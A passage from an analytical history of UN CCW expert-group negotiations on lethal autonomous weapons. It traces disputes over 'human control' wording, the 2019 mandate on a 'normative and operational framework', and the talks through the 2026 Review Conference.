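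Acheson accuses Gjorgjinski of favouring Western states. He defended a passage on weapon reviews because it had wide support, but dropped human control, which in Acheson's view had at least as much. But weapon reviews rest on a treaty obligation, and the United States approved of them, though it is not bound by that obligation. IHL does not expressly mention human control, and the United States had opposed the term for years. Even if Gjorgjinski had kept the phrase in his draft until the last minute, he could not have got it adopted.

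Campaigners lost less than their protests suggest. The negotiated part of the 2018 report used "human control" only to describe some states' proposals, and the broader statement that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" was in Gill's summary. The group had not affirmed in 2018 that human control was necessary, so the 2019 report did not withdraw that commitment.

### Guiding principle (c), phrase by phrase

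The 2019 addition to the guiding principles uses the substitute wording throughout. Each of its main phrases allows at least two readings:

| Wording | What supporters of "human control" could read into it | What opponents of the term could read into it |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-machine interaction" | People must control how a weapon selects and attacks targets | Any human contribution counts, including programming and testing |
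| "may take various forms", "at various stages of the life cycle" | People have a role at every stage, including during an attack | Careful work beforehand can replace supervision during an attack |
| "should ensure" | If interaction is too weak to make use lawful, the weapon must stay unused | This is advice, since principles (b), (d) and (e) say "must" |
| "applicable international law, in particular IHL" | Human rights law can apply too | IHL is the main test, and ethics is not part of it |
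| "the quality and extent of human-machine interaction" | Some kinds and amounts of interaction are not enough | Each state decides for itself, and there is no minimum |
| "the operational context" | Someone must consider the circumstances of the particular attack | A general setting is enough, such as use at sea |
| "characteristics and capabilities of the weapons system as a whole" | An unpredictable weapon needs closer control | A precise and reliable weapon needs less |

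The artillery weapon easily satisfies the right-hand reading because engineers designed and tested it, two states reviewed it, and a crew chooses where to fire it. On the stricter reading, much depends on whether the crew knows what else is inside the 200-metre circle. Principle (c) mentions the relevant considerations but does not specify how much the crew needs to know, or who decides whether it knows enough.

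Moyes found the principle useful because it ties human–machine interaction to compliance with the law and treats both the weapon and its setting as relevant. He also thought its reference to operational context implied that some of the interaction should happen when a person can take that context into account. But he called it "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". The ICRC (2019) welcomed the principle without that reservation.

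Principle (c) excludes the view that the human role has no bearing on whether a weapon's use is lawful, but few if any delegations held that view. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin see a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, and the principle expresses roughly that consensus.

### The deleted term returns

In November 2019 Gjorgjinski used the phrase "human control" repeatedly in his own summary, which did not need the delegations' consent. Paragraph 19 records that "many" delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for compliance with IHL, while "some" questioned whether the concept was useful. Gjorgjinski also wrote that delegations had found no understanding of the concept that was "useful and unproblematic to all". Austria could cite the sentence about "many" delegations to support its position, and the United States could cite the one about the lack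 of a shared understanding.

The same paragraph shows that supporters of control disagreed among themselves. Some wanted direct human control in both the design and use of a weapon. Delegations were divided on whether a person had to supervise the weapon in real time, and some observed that many existing weapons do not allow it.

Paragraph 20 is more practical. Several delegations thought limits on a weapon's running time, range and autonomous functions could help determine whether its use was lawful. Operators would also need to understand the machine, its algorithms and the surroundings. Several delegations held that control depends on being able to intervene after activation, and others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. The summary also records a view that human judgement stays valid only if made reasonably close in time to the attack. This requirement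 would narrow the gap between the American term and its rival, because a commander who must decide shortly before an attack cannot rely on a judgement made at the design stage.

The two kinds of rule that Gjorgjinski set out in paragraph 34 would lead to different negotiations. If the rule required direct control with exceptions, states would have to agree on an exemption for each type of weapon that works without it, probably starting with air defences. If the rule required meaningful control and prohibited certain classes of weapon, states could keep all other weapons as long as their control over them was meaningful, and they would argue about that word instead. Gjorgjinski wrote "meaningful (or another adjective)", so he was evidently open to changing the adjective. The paragraph is probably his most useful contribution to the dispute, because it let delegations choose between two structures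 for a rule without first agreeing on a term.

### September 2020 and after

The United States had agreed to discuss human control. In September 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 referred to "meaningful human control". Italy, for example, called human control "fundamental" to the lawful development and use of weapons.

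The count comes from an organisation that campaigns for the term and relies largely on its own notes of the meeting. The 16 are states that referred to meaningful human control as a term "they or others embraced", so some may not have adopted it themselves. The 30 include Egypt, which had signed the CCW but not ratified it. They do not include Australia, although another note in the same report cites it for supporting control over weapons systems. Russia was absent, and the 46 speakers were well under half of the CCW's membership. Even if the count is off by a few states, "human control" was still the usual term among those who spoke.

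The count is weaker as evidence of support for a ban. Human Rights Watch argues that states which stressed meaningful human control implicitly endorsed a prohibition on weapons that lack it. But its 16 states include India, which opposed a treaty, and Japan, which opposed starting negotiations. Both could use the phrase because it had no agreed meaning, and they might well have dropped it if states had agreed on the campaigners' meaning.

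A joint paper by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand was more specific about what human control should involve. As Ireland presented the paper, people should have enough control to supervise a weapon, prevent it from redefining its mission without human approval, and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions. Limits on time and area should ensure that the weapon carries out the decisions, including the legal assessments, that people made when planning the attack. A military could test for these conditions. The nine states included both Germany, which did not support treaty negotiations, and the three states that had proposed them in 2018, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still agree on the human role.

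Gjorgjinski's summary of the session, dated April 2021, reports wide support for the view that IHL requires "human control, involvement or judgement" when armed forces use weapons. The word "or" lets each state choose its own term. The formula had barely changed since 2018, when Gill wrote "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement". Gjorgjinski also saw "an emerging consensus" that nobody could lawfully use fully autonomous weapons "beyond human control". Even the United States had accepted that a weapon with erratic effects would be unlawful.

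The GGE's more recent drafts join the rival terms with "and". In November 2024 the working draft treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch (2025) quotes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from a paper the chair circulated in May 2025, and notes that he asked delegations whether control had to be direct, as Gjorgjinski had asked in 2019. In a United Nations transcript of talks on the draft, Greece accepts "control and human judgment" in paragraph 36, though it preferred the earlier wording. A text with "and" requires both, which the United States had resisted in 2019, but "context-appropriate" leaves how much of each is needed as open as the American directive's "appropriate levels" does.

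## Agreeing on further work in 2019 and resuming without Russia in 2020

Gjorgjinski's 2019 report also had to recommend what the GGE should do in 2020 and 2021, before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Russia and the United States opposed a recommendation to negotiate a treaty, and most other states wanted something more than another two years of talks. Finding a phrase that both sides would accept took about five months.

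### From "instrument" to "framework"

Paragraph 14 of the draft for the June consultation proposed two more years of talks to "work towards developing a framework" and used the term "normative instrument". In its statement on 28 June, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) called this the only line of the recommendations that mattered. The Campaign could not tell what a "normative instrument" would be in practice, suspected that it would not be legally binding, and asked for the words "launch negotiations" instead. It also asked what the working groups proposed elsewhere in the draft would do "if the goal is unclear", since such groups had helped the CCW in the past when states were already writing a treaty.

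The wording changed three more times:

| Date | Wording on the work for 2020–2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 draft | "work towards developing a framework"; "normative instrument" | |
| 19 August draft | "continue the clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks" | The line no longer mentions an instrument |
| Report adopted on 22 August | "clarification, consideration [and development] of aspects of the normative and operational framework" | "Development" is in brackets, and the work covers only "aspects" |
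| November 2019 decision | The same words without brackets | "Development" stays |

Acheson writes that the August draft was deliberately vague, so that "frameworks" could mean whatever a delegation wanted. States that sought a ban could take the term to mean negotiating a treaty. The United States was convinced that it meant only this and objected for that reason. Other opponents of a treaty argued that a framework could be political guidelines or something weaker.

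The later changes made the phrase easier for the United States to accept. A state could agree to work on "aspects" without agreeing that they would ever make up a complete framework. "The" framework, in the singular, could also refer to one that already existed, made up of IHL and each country's own procedures. The United States used the phrase this way in September 2020, when it spoke of "strengthening" the framework. Its proposals required no new rules. They were good practices for accountability, weapon reviews and human–machine interaction, an account of how existing rules on responsibility apply, and examples of technology that reduces risks to civilians. In a separate statement for that session, the United States listed using the technology "to achieve humanitarian and security benefits" as one of the principal challenges.

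By 2020, Bruun reports, the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom were offering a "normative and operational framework" as the alternative to a treaty. The United States had resisted that phrase in 2019 because it seemed to promise a treaty.

"Clarification" and "consideration" could end with a better explanation of existing rules, whereas "development" implied that something new might result. Russia objected on procedural grounds, saying that the GGE had no right to change its own mandate and that only the 2021 Review Conference could do so, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. Russia was right that the GGE could not change its own mandate, because the states parties set it, but waiting for the Review Conference would have put off any work on new rules until the conference that was supposed to receive the results.

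Campaigners objected to the ambiguity for two reasons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had warned in June that governments could use measures short of new law to justify further investment in autonomous weapons. The text also did not guarantee action at the end of the two years, which led Acheson to compare the talks to "a master class in kicking the can down the road". The Campaign accepted that "constructive ambiguity" might help diplomacy within the CCW, but did not think it answered public concern about the weapons.

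### The night of 21 August

When the GGE began the last day of its August session, these words were still in dispute and Russia had proposed amendments to every paragraph. Russia wanted to remove the references to ethics and morality as well as those to "human control". It also wanted the text to deal with specific weapon systems instead of "emerging technologies", the term the CCW had used for years. According to Acheson, Australia, China, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States also tried to weaken the draft, though less aggressively.

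The meeting ended at 03:08 on 22 August. Russia did not get everything it asked for, because the adopted report still refers to ethics and to international law in general. Acheson reports that the text does not mention human rights or human dignity and no longer contains guidance for future work. Earlier drafts had suggested subjects for three streams of work, on the legal, technological and military aspects of the weapons, but these suggestions were removed during the night of 20 August. Delegations could not agree on the details of separate working groups, and settled for devoting some of the GGE's official days to each aspect.

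The GGE left two questions to the states parties' meeting in November. One was whether to keep the word "development", which the GGE left in square brackets, the usual mark for wording that states have not agreed on. The other was how many days to meet over the next two years. The draft of 19 August had proposed 30, split equally between 2020 and 2021, and by the end of the session delegations were considering 20, 25 or 30.

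Deferring the two questions allowed the GGE to adopt the rest of the report. If Gjorgjinski had insisted on settling them that night, Russia could have withheld its consent from the whole report, including the eleven guiding principles. The deferral also partly met Russia's objection, because the states parties would now decide on the mandate.

### The chair's case for "development"

Gjorgjinski issued his summary on 8 November, five days before the states parties met. He had not ranked the policy options, but he did take a position on future work. In the summary, published by the United Nations, he "strongly encouraged" states to adopt the formula with "development" included, and described it as a "hard-won space for consensus" that fitted the GGE's existing mandate. He also reported "a strong momentum toward consensus" on the word. That was generous, since Russia was still opposed, but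 it may have made Russia less comfortable holding out.

He then said what the two adjectives might mean, which the negotiated report had left open:

- The **normative** part could set the boundaries of acceptable autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, "whether toward exceptions or prohibitions".
- The **operational** part could collect best practices for designing, deploying and using weapons within those boundaries.

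On this reading, states would first have to decide what is acceptable and then share advice on how to stay within those limits. Gjorgjinski's version was therefore more demanding than the phrase itself, though he allowed that drawing boundaries might not be possible and did not say whether they should be legally binding. The proposals the United States made in 2020 belong almost entirely to the operational part.

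His work plan gave two-fifths of the official days to the legal, technological and military aspects in 2020, and three-fifths to the framework in 2021. The last fifth would be only for negotiation, presumably of the recommendations to the Review Conference. With 25 days in total, this would have meant ten days in 2020 and fifteen in 2021. The plan partly answered the Campaign's complaint about an unclear goal, because it set a deadline for the group to produce something. It also sorted the available material by level of agreement. Four paragraphs of the August report had consensus as worded, four others identified points that needed more work, and the summary contained ideas on which states had not agreed.

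### The November decision

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that almost all states wanted 30 days of meetings, because the seven formal days of 2019 had forced too much work into informal sessions. France complained that those sessions had no interpretation, which put some delegations at a disadvantage. Only Russia opposed the increase, arguing that ten days a year were enough and that the CCW could not afford more.

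The convention was short of money, and Brehm writes in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, an article for the campaign group Article 36, that the finances of its support staff took up much of the November debate. But Russia had also boycotted the informal consultations, so other states could negotiate with it only in formal meetings, and a limit on formal days left less time to do so.

The states parties kept the word "development" and gave the GGE ten days in 2020. For 2021 they set a range of ten to twenty days and left the exact number to their next annual meeting. The two-year total could still be either Russia's 20 days or the majority's 30, so they had postponed the decision again. Russia had opposed "development" in August, but it lost little by accepting the word, because the GGE could only make "consensus recommendations" on the development of the framework and Russia could block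 any it disliked.

Whether the decision changed the mandate is also open to interpretation. It repeats the 2016 wording about exploring "possible recommendations on options" and adds the framework as a subject for those recommendations. Gjorgjinski had presented this addition as consistent with the old mandate, but Bruun calls it an amendment in a later SIPRI chapter, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

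The meeting reached its decision in private. Acheson (2019) reports in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* that delegates negotiated the final report in small rooms without interpretation, and that campaign groups had to stay outside. Several governments objected. Acheson wrote before the official report appeared and told readers to check the account against it, but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, who cite the official report, report the same outcome.

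Brehm thought the mandate left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". In the same piece, Article 36 announced one such initiative, to build support for a "normative and operational framework", by which it meant international rules including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### A year of argument about format

Kārkliņš was due to chair two sessions in 2020, on 22–26 June and 10–14 August. Governments had begun preparing when the pandemic started. Brazil held a symposium in February, and Germany held a forum on 1–2 April, which it had moved online. More than 300 people from 70 countries registered for the German event, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum*.

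The formal talks were harder to move online. France, the United States and most other states were willing to meet remotely or in a hybrid format. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in Geneva. Bruun reports that Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also criticised remote meetings, because of time differences and unequal access to technology. All three wanted binding rules, so not all opposition to the format came from a wish to slow the talks. Bruun still suspects that some states, particularly Russia, may have used the dispute to halt the process.

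While the dates were uncertain, Kārkliņš asked states to explain in writing how they understood the guiding principles and applied them at home. Twenty-six states parties, including Russia, sent commentaries, as did the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations.

A paper on "commonalities" drew six points from the replies. Most repeat the guiding principles, though one adds that weapon reviews must pay particular attention to the unusual features of these technologies. The most useful point is that states need to work further on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires, because a framework would have to specify this. In their replies, states also disagreed about the principles themselves. Finland and France considered them ready for governments to put into practice, while the Non-Aligned Movement said they needed further work.

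Bruun credits the paper to Kārkliņš, but it came out after Gjorgjinski had replaced him as chair. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a letter from the new chair on 27 August and dates the paper 15 September, while UNODA dates it 1 September. Kārkliņš probably prepared most of the paper and left Gjorgjinski to present it.

### The September session and its status

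The GGE met in hybrid form on 21–25 September. Delegates from 56 of the 125 states parties took part, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Stop Killer Robots counted an average of 90 states at the eight earlier meetings. Russia, which had asked for a postponement until 2021, did not attend.

The last agenda item was the framework. Chile listed what it saw as common ground, including the need for legally binding rules and the application of human rights law and international criminal law as well as IHL. Not all states accepted the list, and the United States had brought its own list of good practices and existing law. Most delegations welcomed Chile's attempt to find consensus, which Bruun takes as a sign of shared political will, although she notes that nobody can assume Russia shared it. Gjorgjinski again suggested legal, technological and military work streams, but none started that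 year.

Russia later insisted that the meeting had "no official status" because of its hybrid format. Bruun writes that the GGE agreed to that format. If so, Russia must have let the decision pass, since one objection would have stopped it. Russia may have believed that there was never a valid decision. Denying that the September discussions counted could also protect its veto over them, because an absent state cannot object to a text.

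The UN documents partly support both sides. UNODA lists an agenda and a programme of work for the GGE with official document numbers, as it would for any session, but its list for 2020 contains no agreed report.

The dispute spread to the rest of the CCW. Reaching Critical Will lists a draft programme for the GGE's November session dated 27 October, six days before the session was due to start. The session was postponed, which Bruun attributes to health restrictions in Geneva. The states parties also postponed their annual meeting at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch writes that the disagreement over the status of the September session contributed to this. The annual meeting should have chosen between ten and twenty days of GGE meetings for 2021. States did not agree on dates, a work programme and office holders until April 2021, when they did so in writing.

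### The summary of April 2021

Russia set out its position on the 2020 meetings in a paper dated 13 April 2021. Gjorgjinski's summary of the September 2020 session appeared six days later as working paper WP.7. His 2019 summary had been an addendum to a report that every state had accepted. In 2021 there was no such report, so the new summary had a weaker claim to represent the group.

Human Rights Watch describes the document as the chair's personal observations on the session and on 30 written submissions. The passages Human Rights Watch quotes are in places almost identical to the 2019 summary. Both documents say that the use of force must reflect "human agency and human intention". Both also include limits on a weapon's operation and a warning about gender and racial bias.

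Some of the language in the 2021 summary is firmer than in 2019. The earlier requirement was that operators have "a sufficient understanding" of their machines, while the later one was that they know enough to be confident that a system would "function as intended in a particular attack". This ties the requirement to a specific use of force, so general training before deployment might not satisfy it. The summary contains no position on a prohibition.

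Gjorgjinski repeated his earlier text, which kept ideas available that states had been unable to adopt. The repetition also shows how little their positions had moved in two years. WP.7 did not commit anyone. Russia, the most determined opponent of new rules, was absent from the discussion, so the paper could not show whether Russia had changed its position on anything.

### What became of the formula

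The Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve took over as chair for the August 2021 session. The group was supposed to give the Review Conference a report that December, but "it was not possible" to agree on one, according to the final chair's summary for 2020–2021, as reported in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate. It scheduled ten more days of expert talks for March and July 2022 (United Nations, 2022).

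The main defence of the open wording, that it kept every state in the talks, is only partly true. Russia accepted the wording in November 2019 but missed the next session, although its stated objection was to the format. Still, a clear mandate to negotiate was not available in 2019, and without the open wording there would probably have been no agreed programme. A treaty process outside the CCW was not ready either. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin thought it would need a state to lead and pay for it, and could not see which state would. Austria came closest, inviting all states to a meeting in Vienna the day after the September 2020 session closed.

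The criticism that the wording only postponed the choice is stronger for the years after 2021, because the GGE missed the deadline Gjorgjinski had attached to it. The wording had not required either side to concede anything in the meantime. It also gave treaty supporters a reason to stay in a forum where Russia could block them, even though the Campaign had warned in June 2019 that those states would go elsewhere if the CCW remained "all talk and no action".

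The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, considered a much clearer proposal. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had suggested thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol to be finished by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed the idea early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), written from a pro-treaty viewpoint, describes what happened next. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and, after several more versions, "an instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",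 but Russia refused both, and they were removed by half past three.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the talks among the CCW's 128 states parties will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

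The new wording goes further than the 2019 formula because states must now work on a document, not just on "aspects" of a framework. But they have not decided whether the document will be binding. The Campaign had objected to the "normative instrument" in Gjorgjinski's June 2019 draft for the same reason.
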